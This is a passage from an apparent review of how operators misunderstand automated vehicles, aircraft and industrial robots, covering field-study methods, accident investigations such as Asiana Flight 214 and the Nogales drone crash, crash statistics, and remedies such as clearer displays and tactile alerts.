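A participant in that test of a stop display would spend perhaps half an hour near a robot that could not move, whereas a warehouse worker may pass the same robot every day for years, can get hurt by it, and may see some kinds of stop only once or twice. Field methods examine what people understand in working conditions like the warehouse worker's. They reach experienced users with settled habits and have a better chance of observing rare events. But researchers have less control over what happens and more difficulty establishing what state the machine was in.

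An error rate from the field also depends on what the researchers count as an error, what they divide the count by, and whom the count leaves out.

| Method | What counts as an error | Denominator | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner survey checked against equipment records | A wrong answer about one's own machine | Owners who answered | People who don't take surveys |
| Observed drive with an interview | An action or remark that does not fit the active mode | Drivers, or chances to make the error | People unwilling to have an observer |
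| Thinking aloud | A spoken belief that conflicts with the system's state | Changes of state during the drive | Thoughts that people don't voice |
| Repeated drives over weeks | A false belief that survives practice | Drivers who finish | Dropouts |
| Vehicle or robot log | Inputs that do not suit the mode | Occasions when the error was possible | The person's reasons |
| Confidential incident report | Whatever the reporter recognised as a mistake | Unknown | People who never noticed, or kept quiet |
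| Unannounced stop drill | Choosing the wrong control, or stopping too late | People drilled | Other shifts, contractors and visitors |

### Owners who did not know what their car had

A driver who doesn't know that a car has lane keeping is unlikely to know whether it is on. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked American drivers whether their own cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and how sure they were. They ran the survey online over three days in the summer of 2025 and kept 1,487 of 2,821 responses, all from people who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later whose maker lists both systems as standard.

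Of these drivers, 17.1% believed their cars had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% believed they had no lane keeping. Yet slightly more were very or fully confident about lane keeping (77.5%) than about adaptive cruise control (73.4%). Estimated accuracy for lane keeping was higher among owners of newer cars, rising from about 61% for 2021 cars to over 90% for 2025 cars.

The team inferred each car's equipment from a Consumer Reports catalogue without inspecting the car, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been right. A more serious limit is that every car in the sample should have had both systems, so someone who answered "yes" to everything would have got a perfect score. The survey therefore could not detect people who think their car has a system that it lacks, which is probably the more dangerous mistake. The same limit complicates the trend by model year, because owners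 of new cars may assume that a new car has everything. Adding owners whose cars lack one of the systems would show whether owners of newer cars really know more.

Drivers who were confident and right mostly said they had used the system. Those who were unsure and wrong were especially likely to say they had never tried it or had received no information. Mohammad and colleagues suggest a guided first use, which seems sensible, but the survey cannot show that use produces knowledge, since people who do not know they have lane keeping have little reason to try it.

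The participants came from a paid online panel, and 62% were 44 or younger, although buyers of new cars tend to be older. Mohammad and colleagues think awareness among car owners in general may be lower than they found.

### Watching people drive

Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 people driving a Level 2 car on a public highway. Drivers had trouble with the physical controls and accidentally disengaged the automation many times, and sometimes they wrongly believed afterwards that it was still driving. A questionnaire could easily miss this, because drivers who never notice the mistake can't report it. An earlier study by Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, found mode errors and excessive trust in videos of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot. Carmakers may have improved their controls and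 displays since then, so both studies are better evidence of how such mistakes arise than of how common they are now.

The results of the Gothenburg drives, which used a hidden driver, depend heavily on how errors are counted. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) reanalyses the recordings of the sixteen drivers from the study by Kim and colleagues and sorts their errors into three types. Because it uses the same drivers, it is not independent confirmation of the earlier study.

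| Type of error | Definition | Cases | Drivers, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Not doing something the car had requested | 2 | 2 |
| Commission | Doing something wrong, unsuitable or unnecessary | 37 | 5 |
| Mode confusion | Acting or speaking as if the car were in another state | 25 | 8 |

Five of the 16 drivers made all 37 errors of commission, so the average of more than two per driver makes the problem look more widespread than it was. The Level 3 mode was available for only about eight minutes in each direction, which gave drivers few chances to misuse it. More of them might have done so on a longer drive.

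The findings also depend on how confusion is defined. Novakazi and colleagues left out deliberate experiments, such as pressing the accelerator to see what would happen, which seems right. But they counted some drivers as confused partly because those drivers kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road in Level 3. A driver may do that out of caution while knowing that the car does not require it. The two errors of omission are more convincing evidence of confusion. After a takeover request, these drivers repositioned their hands on the wheel instead of holding down the two buttons, much as the survey on overriding car automation would suggest.

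Each driver used two displays, one of which the team had redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Fifteen of the 25 cases of mode confusion occurred with the redesigned display. The study was too small to show that the redesigned display was worse, but there is no sign that it solved the problem. All sixteen drivers commuted by car and already used adaptive cruise control, so the study did not test how people new to automation would manage.

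### Thinking aloud in a traffic jam

Few ordinary drivers have long experience of Level 3, and some carmakers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which they work. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated a Level 3 system in real Dutch traffic jams in November 2024 for *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Participants sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a professional driver drove from the front. The participants said what they were thinking during the drive.

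The eight participants with usable recordings were professionals who train driving examiners. Over an average of about 73 minutes each, they received a total of 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. They took over another 43 times by choice, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic.

The participants' remarks show that they kept looking for the reason behind each request, which reaction times would not reveal. One said, "I do not know why, because we are just staying in the line." Another guessed that the car had reacted to a motorcyclist, and a third suspected the traffic lights. The experimenters triggered some requests at random, so sometimes there was no reason to find. Such remarks could be used to test understanding by comparing each guess with the experimenter's actual reason.

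A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drew five themes from the study's transcripts, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. The prompt was about what people need during a change of control, not what they got wrong, and the study did not count errors. Other language models produced broadly similar themes, although all the models could have missed the same things.

The participants mostly kept watching the road even though Level 3 allowed them not to. Their behaviour is a poor guide to what other drivers would do. Examiners watch traffic for a living, and one of them attributed his alertness to professional habit. Having to talk about the traffic probably kept them attentive too, and the information form had told them the car was a Wizard of Oz vehicle. Bazilinskyy and colleagues present the behaviour as a standard for driving tests rather than a prediction of how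 the public would behave.

### What practice does not correct

A single drive cannot show whether people's mistakes disappear once they get used to a car. *Driver interaction with a semi-autonomous vehicle on the road* (2020) reports that experienced drivers understood an automated car's limits better and took over more smoothly, but the study had only five participants. The experienced drivers may also have differed from the others in ways besides experience, so following the same people over time is more informative.

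In *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, Sullivan and Flannagan had 32 people drive one of two late-2010s cars on a highway for an hour and a half, once a week for five weeks. One person dropped out after three drives. The drivers read extracts from the owner's manual at the start and answered the same questions after every drive.

Over the five weeks, the drivers came to rate lane keeping as less suitable for roadworks, potholes and roads with cyclists or pedestrians. But they continued to believe that adaptive cruise control detected vehicles of every size (average agreement was 4.5 out of 5), although the manuals said it might miss small ones. This is understandable, because the cruise control kept responding to the traffic ahead, and a driver might go years without encountering a vehicle it missed.

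Some false beliefs may even come from experience. Sullivan and Flannagan compared drivers of two cars with similar cruise controls. One car constantly steered towards the centre of the lane, while the other steered only near the edge. Drivers of the first car rated its cruise control as more suitable for curves and stopped vehicles. The researchers suspect that the constant steering made the whole car seem more capable, but the cars also differed in size and price.

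*Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) followed ten commuters in Iowa who drove a Tesla Model S to work and back for a week, using Autopilot only on a divided highway. Nine then answered questions about what the car would do in various situations. Eight knew not to use the system on ice, but only two knew that the car would not respond to roundabouts, junctions or red lights. The others had no chance to learn this on the highway. The software dates from around 2019, and Tesla has since sold software that does respond to traffic lights, so some of the correct answers would be different for a newer car.

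Practice also changes habits. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a study in which new users of a Level 2 car did more secondary tasks over time and felt less uneasy about not watching the automation closely. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reports on a study that followed drivers of Level 2 cars for several weeks to see how familiarity affected their workload, arousal and attentiveness. Such measures can show that a driver has relaxed, but not whether the driver has forgotten the car's limits or decided that they rarely matter.

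### Logs, reports and drills

Logs cover far more time than any observer could and don't rely on anyone's memory, but it is hard to choose the right denominator for the rates calculated from them. Suppose the MiR250 robots in a warehouse restart by themselves after 2,000 protective stops in a month, and in 20 cases they stop again within three seconds because someone is in the way. Those cases are 1% of all automatic restarts, but if cameras show that a person was close by in only 100 of the 2,000 cases, they are 20% of the restarts that could have surprised anyone. In some of the 20 cases, the person may have stepped in front of the robot knowing that it would stop, and the log would not record someone who was startled and jumped clear.

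Confidential reports can add the operator's own account of what happened. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, to describe mistakes that may have caused no damage and that their employers might never have discovered. These reports are useful for finding kinds of confusion that nobody had thought to test, but not for estimating how common they are. If one autopilot attracts twice as many reports as another, it may be more confusing, or more aircraft may have it, or its pilots may be more willing to report problems.

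Researchers can survey pilots who would never file a report, for example about automation surprise, in which the automation does something the pilot did not expect. But surprise is an imperfect sign of misunderstanding, because a fault can surprise a pilot who understands the automation, and a pilot who misunderstands it will not be surprised until the aircraft does something that contradicts their mental model. Such a survey also misses confusion that pilots have forgotten or never noticed.

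An unannounced drill can reveal misunderstandings that nobody has noticed. At a mine with driverless haul trucks, a supervisor could hand a worker a card saying that a particular truck must stop now, then record which control the worker chooses and how long it takes. The trucks should be parked so that a wrong choice puts nobody at risk. The supervisor should then ask what would make the truck move again and who could do it, because a worker can choose the right control and still be wrong about how the truck restarts. Workers will tell each other about the drill, so the first attempts on each shift are the most informative.

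Companies could test remote operators in a similar way. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to check whether security staff spot them. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes into its remote assistants' work during quiet periods, as long as the answers never reached a car. If 200 of these scenes showed a school bus with its stop arms out, the company could count how many its staff had answered with "No". A list of traffic violations cannot provide this count because it leaves out correct answers and unreported mistakes.

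### One log entry, three explanations

Novakazi and colleagues came close to combining these methods. They found an error on video, checked what the driver was saying at that moment, then looked for an explanation in the interview. One driver tried to switch on Level 3 in the city, where it was not available. He had read that such systems worked well there, so the team attributed the error to his expectations rather than the display. They named a cause only when the sources agreed, but they had to pick one main cause for each error even when several were plausible.

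Asking the driver a question at the right moment, called a probe, would make the test stronger. For example, if a car's log shows that a driver turned the wheel, which switched off the steering assistance, and then let go for five seconds, a recorded voice could immediately ask whether the assistance was on just then. A researcher could then interview the driver later that day.

| Answer to the voice | Explanation in the interview | What happened |
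|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "Turning the wheel doesn't switch it off" | The driver does not know how the system works (type 1) |
| "Yes" | "I know it switches off, but I didn't notice" | The driver lost track of the active mode (type 2) |
| "No" | "I needed both hands to open a bottle" | The driver knowingly took a risk |

The log entry is the same in every case, but the researcher needs it to know that "yes" was the wrong answer. The voice identifies the driver with the bottle, who might otherwise claim afterwards to have been confused. The interview shows whether a driver didn't know the rule or missed a change of mode. A cabin camera would help show whether the driver checked the display before answering.

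The same combination can produce a rate. Suppose a fleet's logs contain 50,000 cases in which turning the wheel switched off the steering assistance, and in 1,000 of them the driver then let go. Researchers question a random 100 of these drivers and find that 60 thought the assistance was still on. This suggests that drivers relied on assistance that was off in about 600 of the 50,000 cases, or 1.2%. With a sample of 100, the true number could plausibly be anywhere between about 500 and 700. The estimate could be further off if the drivers who refuse to answer are the ones who knowingly took a risk. It also leaves out drivers who had the same false belief but kept hold of the wheel.

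## How misunderstanding leads to accidents

Most of the 600 drivers in that example would get home unharmed. Wrongly believing that the steering assistance is on does no damage if the road stays straight for the next few seconds, or if a chime sounds in time. A misunderstanding causes an accident only when a whole chain of events occurs:

1. The system enters a state that matters, such as one in which it no longer controls speed.
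2. The operator misreads that state.
3. The operator does something because of the misreading, or fails to do something.
4. No barrier intervenes, such as an alarm, a colleague or a device that blocks the dangerous movement.
5. Harm follows.

An operator can hold the false belief long before the system changes state. A worker may believe for years that a red robot always waits for a button press, and then encounter one that doesn't. On the USS John S. McCain, by contrast, the whole chain took a few minutes.

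To attribute an accident to misunderstanding, an investigator needs evidence of what the operator believed at the time, rather than a guess based on the outcome. The investigator also needs a reason to think that a correct belief would have changed the operator's actions early enough to prevent the harm. A false belief may have been irrelevant, as it would be if a driver was wrong about the active mode but had fallen asleep. Misunderstanding doesn't have to be the only cause of an accident, and usually other causes contribute too.

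### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines approached San Francisco too slowly and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls had 9,684 flight hours but only about 33 in the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time.

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) follows the official report step by step. The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected a mode called flight level change, expecting it to steepen the descent. This mode takes the aircraft to a preselected altitude, which the captain had already set to 3,000 feet in case the pilots had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that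 leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The display showed the change, but neither the pilots nor the relief first officer sitting behind them noticed it.

The captain told investigators he had believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the selected speed even after he had moved the levers by hand. FlightGlobal reported that he was "astonished" that it had not. When the instructor said "It's low", he raised the nose without adding thrust, which fits this account. Others shared his misunderstanding, which makes his account more credible, even though a pilot has a motive to blame the automation after a crash. His ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and "still didn't understand it", and an FAA test pilot had not understood the similar system on the Boeing 787.

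The outcome would probably have been different if the crew had correctly understood what the automation was doing. The aircraft slowed to its target speed of 137 knots at about 500 feet and kept slowing, with the engines still idling. At the recorded rates of descent, the crew had roughly half a minute left before impact, which was enough time to push the thrust levers forward.

But the captain could have noticed the falling speed on his instruments without knowing anything about HOLD. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes, along with a badly managed descent and a late decision to abandon the landing. It names fatigue as a contributing factor. The false belief helps explain the poor monitoring, since people have less reason to check something they think is automatic.

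The safeguards also failed. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 500 feet, but according to Lacagnina, pilots across the industry continue about 97% of unstable approaches. The low-speed warning came at 120 knots, too late to recover, because Boeing had designed it for cruising flight. The crew also nearly restored speed control without knowing it. Each pilot had a switch for the flight director, which displays steering guidance. The crew turned off each switch at some point, but the two were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have begun maintaining 137 knots.

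### The lever that shut off the fuel

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes two nearly identical control consoles at the ground station. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a colleague operated the camera from the second.

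Each console had a "condition lever". On the console flying the drone, the forward position kept the fuel valve open and the middle position closed it, stopping the engine. On the console controlling the camera, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the camera console without consulting the checklist, which called for moving that console's lever forward first. The lever was still in the middle, so the transfer shut off the fuel.

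It is unclear whether the pilot misunderstood the lever. He said he had not matched the two consoles, but he may have known what the lever would do and forgotten in his hurry. If so, knowing the console better might not have prevented the lapse.

His later mistake is a clearer case of misunderstanding. He saw that the drone was losing altitude but did not know why. The second console was not showing engine data on its main display, and the system used the same tone for every fault. He could not tell whether this console had also frozen, so he sent the drone into the automatic routine for a lost data link, which could not restart the engine. The NTSB found that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. In July 2004, the crew of a similar Coast Guard drone lost the engine after switching positions and restarted it, which supports that finding.

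### Two crashes with BlueCruise

In early 2024, two drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. The crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killed three people in the stationary vehicles. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

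The San Antonio driver told police at the scene that BlueCruise had been on, so he knew which mode was active. He also seems to have followed the mode changes earlier in the trip. The car twice switched from hands-free to hands-required operation and alerted him, and both times he put force on the wheel within two seconds.

The driver may still have misunderstood what the mode did. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for it could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the limit, and a driver who had watched the car slow for traffic many times could easily expect it to stop. But there is no record that this driver expected that, and he declined the NTSB's requests for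 an interview.

The NTSB attributes the crash to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and to overreliance on the automation. The driver may have relied on it too much because of a specific false belief about stopped vehicles, habit, or a vague confidence that the car would cope. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Knowing about the 65 mph limit might have made him look up for longer, but the evidence can't establish that. The driver of the stationary Honda, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times Texas's legal limit, which may be why the car was stopped in the lane.

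Mode confusion is an even weaker explanation for the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the driver, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, that she was probably distracted by her phone, and that she was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. A perfect understanding of BlueCruise would have done little to prevent any of these. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford cover better detection of distraction, automatic emergency braking and limits on speed, but not a clearer mode display.

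### When nobody can ask the operator

It is hardest to find evidence of what an operator believed when the operator has died. The technology site Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* describes a 34-year-old American who operated a die-casting machine. In 1984, he crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

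According to Hackaday, the worker had "apparently" judged the back of the robot to be safe. This is plausible, since a worker would naturally watch the end that handles the parts. But he may instead have known the danger and thought he could be quick enough to avoid it, so the case does not meet the first condition.

In Japan in 1981, a robot arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had climbed over its safety fence. The evidence of misunderstanding concerns his colleagues, who did not know that opening the fence would cut the power. Even if they had known, it is doubtful that they could have saved him, because he died within moments, according to Hackaday.

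### How often it happens

The most detailed official count is in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It sorts 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
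| The Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Too little information to classify | 131 | 4 |
| The driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 111 crashes involving accidental overrides are the closest to mode confusion. In each, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving at speed. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

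These crashes make up 12% of the total, or 19% without the crashes that NHTSA excluded as unclassifiable, unrelated or another driver's fault. Both figures could be too high or too low as estimates of the share of crashes caused by misunderstanding. They could be too high because NHTSA inferred from the vehicle data that drivers "may have" switched off the steering unknowingly, and some may have known that it was off. They could be too low because some of the 211 drivers who hit something in their path may have believed that the car would brake for it. The data on those 211 crashes are better evidence of inattention than of what the drivers believed. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible before the crash in 109 of them, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds.

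In an earlier analysis of 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, NHTSA found that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average. A count of only those crashes in which Autopilot was on at impact could therefore miss crashes in which it had been driving until just before. The figures in the table also predate Tesla's December 2023 recall, which was partly meant to reduce mode confusion. In 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate.

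Regulators cannot use such counts to reliably estimate the overall share of crashes that involve misunderstanding, because records of both the crashes and the drivers' beliefs are incomplete. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which a device such as an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Ford's data programmes did not transmit data on airbag deployment, and the NTSB concluded that the federal database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete. Even a complete database would not show what drivers believed. The San Antonio car's monitoring system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact, although its camera image from two seconds before impact appears to show one eye closed and the other half open.

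Figures for factories are even less informative. Hackaday reports at least 61 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2015, or about two and a half a year, but the count does not show how many victims thought the robot would stay still.

### One injury a year

A company can still make a rough estimate for its own site by multiplying the links of the chain. Suppose that workers walk up to stopped robots 10,000 times a year. In 2% of these entries, the worker wrongly thinks the robot will stay still. The robot restarts during 5% of those entries, and 10% of the restarts injure someone:

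*10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 injury a year*

All these numbers are invented, and small errors in them multiply. If each of the three percentages could be half or double its stated value, the answer could range from one injury every eight years to eight a year.

A good safety record is also weak evidence that workers understand the robot. In the estimate, workers misread it 200 times a year, and 199 of those misreadings do no harm. If injuries occur independently at an average of one a year, about 37% of years will have none. A company that waits for injuries will learn about the problem slowly, but it could find out within days by asking workers what they expect a stopped robot to do.

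The company could install a better display, or an interlock that prevents the robot from restarting while someone is near it. To compare them, suppose that in another 1% of entries the worker knows the robot may restart and goes in anyway. At the same rates of restart and injury, these entries would add half an injury a year.

| Measure | Injuries from misreading | Injuries from knowing risks | Total per year |
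|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A display that halves misreadings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| An interlock that blocks 99% of restarts | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| The same interlock, bypassed in 10% of entries | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The interlock prevents far more injuries than the display, even if workers bypass it in a tenth of entries. This is because it works regardless of what workers believe and also protects those who knowingly take a risk.

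Bypassing safeguards is a realistic concern. Urada and the die-casting operator both got past fences with interlocked openings, since a switch on a gate does not detect a person climbing over. A scanner that covers the floor is harder to avoid, but it can miss someone, and workers who trust it may go in more often. The display can still show why the robot has stopped, which may make workers less inclined to defeat an interlock that seems to hold up production for no reason.

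Similar protection is possible in aircraft. One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block any transfer between the consoles while their levers were in different positions. The block would have to work when the first console had frozen, because that is when a pilot most needs the second. By October 2007, the NTSB still had not received the design details it needed to judge the change.

After the Asiana crash, the NTSB asked Boeing to develop a way to keep an aircraft's combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports that the 777 already had automatic low-speed protection, which was available with the autothrottle turned off but not in HOLD. Few pilots would guess that turning the autothrottle off could give them more protection.

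### Whose misunderstanding?

Critics object that the term "operator misunderstanding", like "operator error", shifts blame away from the people who designed the system. The Nogales crash partly supports this objection. FlightGlobal initially reported that operator error had caused the crash, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the pilot's failure to use the checklist. Yet the first recommendation in the NTSB's *Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007) was to modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine inadvertently. A checklist is a weak safeguard when a lever can change from controlling the camera to cutting off the fuel, especially if the pilot is also dealing with a frozen console.

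Asiana and Boeing disagreed about the automation's role in the crash of Flight 214, and both had an interest in the answer. According to AIN (2014), the airline criticised the autothrottle and the late low-speed alert, while Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that should have warned the crew. Boeing also rejected the NTSB's finding that the system's complexity had contributed, and Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* quotes Boeing's figure of more than 55 million safe landings with the system.

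Boeing's figure shows that accidents of this kind are very rare, but not that pilots understand the system. In the invented warehouse, 199 out of 200 misreadings also end safely. A pilot could misunderstand HOLD for a whole career and never encounter the conditions in which that mistake causes an accident.

It is fairer to divide responsibility by asking whether other competent people with the same training and displays would probably have believed the same thing. In the Asiana accident, it seems they would have, since an instructor and a test pilot were confused by the same feature. Retraining one captain would therefore leave other pilots open to the same confusion. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said at the hearing that he did not see the accident as a matter of crew competency.

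NHTSA likewise described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and called the resulting misuse foreseeable. The 111 accidental overrides also depended on a design choice. Turning the wheel switched off Autopilot's steering until the driver engaged it again, whereas the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended steering assistance and then restored it automatically. Several cars in Kim and colleagues' inventory also switched lane keeping off. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility between the company and the driver, which is a reasonable way to treat a foreseeable mistake.

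The driver in the Philadelphia crash was drunk and speeding and bears most of the responsibility, and most competent drivers would not have driven that way. But the NTSB also faulted Ford for allowing hands-free driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Ford could have prevented that whether or not the driver understood the system.

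## Displays, training and rules meant to improve understanding

A speed limit built into a car works regardless of what the driver believes, but designers can build in protection only against dangers they foresee. Operators have to understand the machine to deal with the others. The table lists seven remedies and the mistakes they could prevent.

| Remedy | Mistake it could prevent | Evidence so far |
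|---|---|---|
| Fewer modes | Mixing up two modes | Indirect |
| The same response to an input in every product | Carrying over a habit from another machine | A survey that shows the problem but doesn't test the remedy |
| A display that states the operator's task | Misjudging one's own duties | A test of knowledge using videos |
| A signal the operator can feel | Missing a change of mode | Flight and driving simulators |
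| A handover that the new controller must confirm | Assuming that someone else has control | Mostly accidents |
| A stop display that states what will end the stop | Expecting a machine to stay still | Little or none |
| Practice with rare states | Failing to recognise a state when it occurs | Driving simulators, with mixed results |

A display, training programme or rule may improve what operators know, how often they recognise the system's current state, or what they do when time is short. These don't always improve together, and few experiments measure all three.

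### Naming the driver's job

Carmakers often name driving automation with marketing in mind, and a name like "Ultimate Pilot" gives little idea of who has to watch the road. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) tested a more informative display. In March 2023, 37 employees of BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, watched videos of dashboards for seven driving systems. Nineteen saw descriptive names such as "Automated Mode" and, for most systems, a short reminder of the driver's duties. The other 18 saw marketing-style names and no reminders.

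The group with the informative display answered 73% of the questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50% in the other group, a large effect of about 1.3 standard deviations. That group was also better at identifying who was performing the driving task (68% against 53%). But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew which activities the driver was allowed to do, such as taking a nap (53% against 44%). The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit there.

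More than half of the informative group said they had relied on the reminders, so their scores partly reflect memory of a sentence they had just read. A driver on the road may not look at that sentence. The marketing-style names were also in English, while the participants were German, which may have widened the gap. Since the names and the reminders changed together, it is unclear which of them helped.

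### Fewer modes and consistent controls

All 37 participants read BASt's explanation of driving automation before watching the videos. It reduces the SAE levels to three roles. A driver supervises the assistance, a user may do other things but must be ready to take over, and a passenger has no driving duties. This fits research cited by Czupi and Shi, which found that laypeople tend to sort driving systems into a few broad categories. Yet the participants who saw marketing-style names still got half of the questions about their role wrong, and a simple scheme is little help to drivers who can't tell which role applies.

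A carmaker could also remove modes. A driver cannot confuse Level 2 with Level 3 in a car that offers only one of them, except through habits from another car. No one seems to have tested this in a direct experiment.

Giving several modes the same label is riskier because it hides important differences between them. BASt's "assisted" category includes cars that steer themselves and cars that only control speed. A driver who knows only that the car is "assisted" might let go of the wheel in one that doesn't steer itself.

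Consistent controls would let drivers carry their habits from one car to another. Kim and colleagues' survey showed the need for such controls but did not test them. A common rule would also take years to reach most drivers, because older cars would not change. In the meantime, someone who rents or borrows a car could still find that it responds to a familiar input in a way they don't expect.

### Signals that people can feel

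Operators must look at a dashboard message to notice it, but they can feel a vibration while looking elsewhere. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* describes an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Aaron Sklar, published in 1999, in which pilots had to notice when the cockpit automation changed its status. Pilots who received only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while those who felt a vibration on the wrist, with or without a visual cue, noticed nearly all of them. For most events, the pilots who received vibrations also responded about a second sooner. They sometimes missed the vibration when they were using that arm, for example to move a control.

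This is good evidence that vibration helps people notice a change, but weaker evidence that they understand what the change means. In Sarter's later study with Mumaw and Wickens, nine pilots looked at the wrong mode and did nothing about it, and a vibration would not have helped them understand why the wrong mode mattered.

In cars, the benefit seems to come mainly from combining signals. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They include these average takeover times, in seconds, from a 2019 study by Yoon and colleagues:

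| Takeover request | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Adding vibration to a visual request saved about half a second, in which a car at 70 mph travels roughly 15 metres. Adding sound as well saved no more time. The standard deviations were about a second, so the times varied more between drivers than between signals.

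More elaborate displays have a mixed record. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 25 simulator experiments on takeover displays. Most found a benefit, quite a few found none, and a few found that the display made things worse, possibly because it gave drivers too much information. Showing the takeover request on the device a driver was already using did not shorten takeover times. Explaining the reason for a takeover improved drivers' awareness of the situation, a benefit that measuring only reaction time would miss.

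### Confirming a handover and explaining a stop

On the USS John S. McCain, nobody at the receiving console had to confirm that they had control of the steering. How much requiring confirmation would help depends on what counts as confirmation. Liang and colleagues distinguish between getting ready to drive, for example by putting a hand on the wheel, and making a first conscious input. Researchers usually define the conscious input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. Two studies cited in their review found that the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because this response is largely a reflex.

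If a car treats a touch on the wheel as the driver accepting control, it may be responding to a reflex. A deliberate action, such as holding down two buttons, is better evidence that the driver has accepted control, but it works only if drivers know about it. Two of the Gothenburg drivers moved their hands on the wheel instead.

Drivers also need different amounts of time to take over. Average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They caution that if the buffer is too long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm. The idea is reasonable but needs more testing, particularly with drivers who respond much more slowly than predicted.

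A stopped robot could similarly display what will end the stop, such as "Moves when the path is clear" or "Waits for Restart". This would correct the belief that every red light means the robot will wait for a button press. No published experiment seems to have tested such a display. The German dashboard experiment offers some indirect support, because its reminders also told people in plain words what to expect. But workers have to be close enough to read the text and know the language.

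### Knowing more and driving the same

Training for driver assistance usually lists the system's limits. There may be too many to remember, so DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tried a video about the driver's responsibility instead. About 40 people drove a simulator with driver assistance while they had another task to do. One group had watched that video, another had watched one about limits, and a third had no training. In every group, an attention monitor was supposed to alert drivers who looked away for three seconds.

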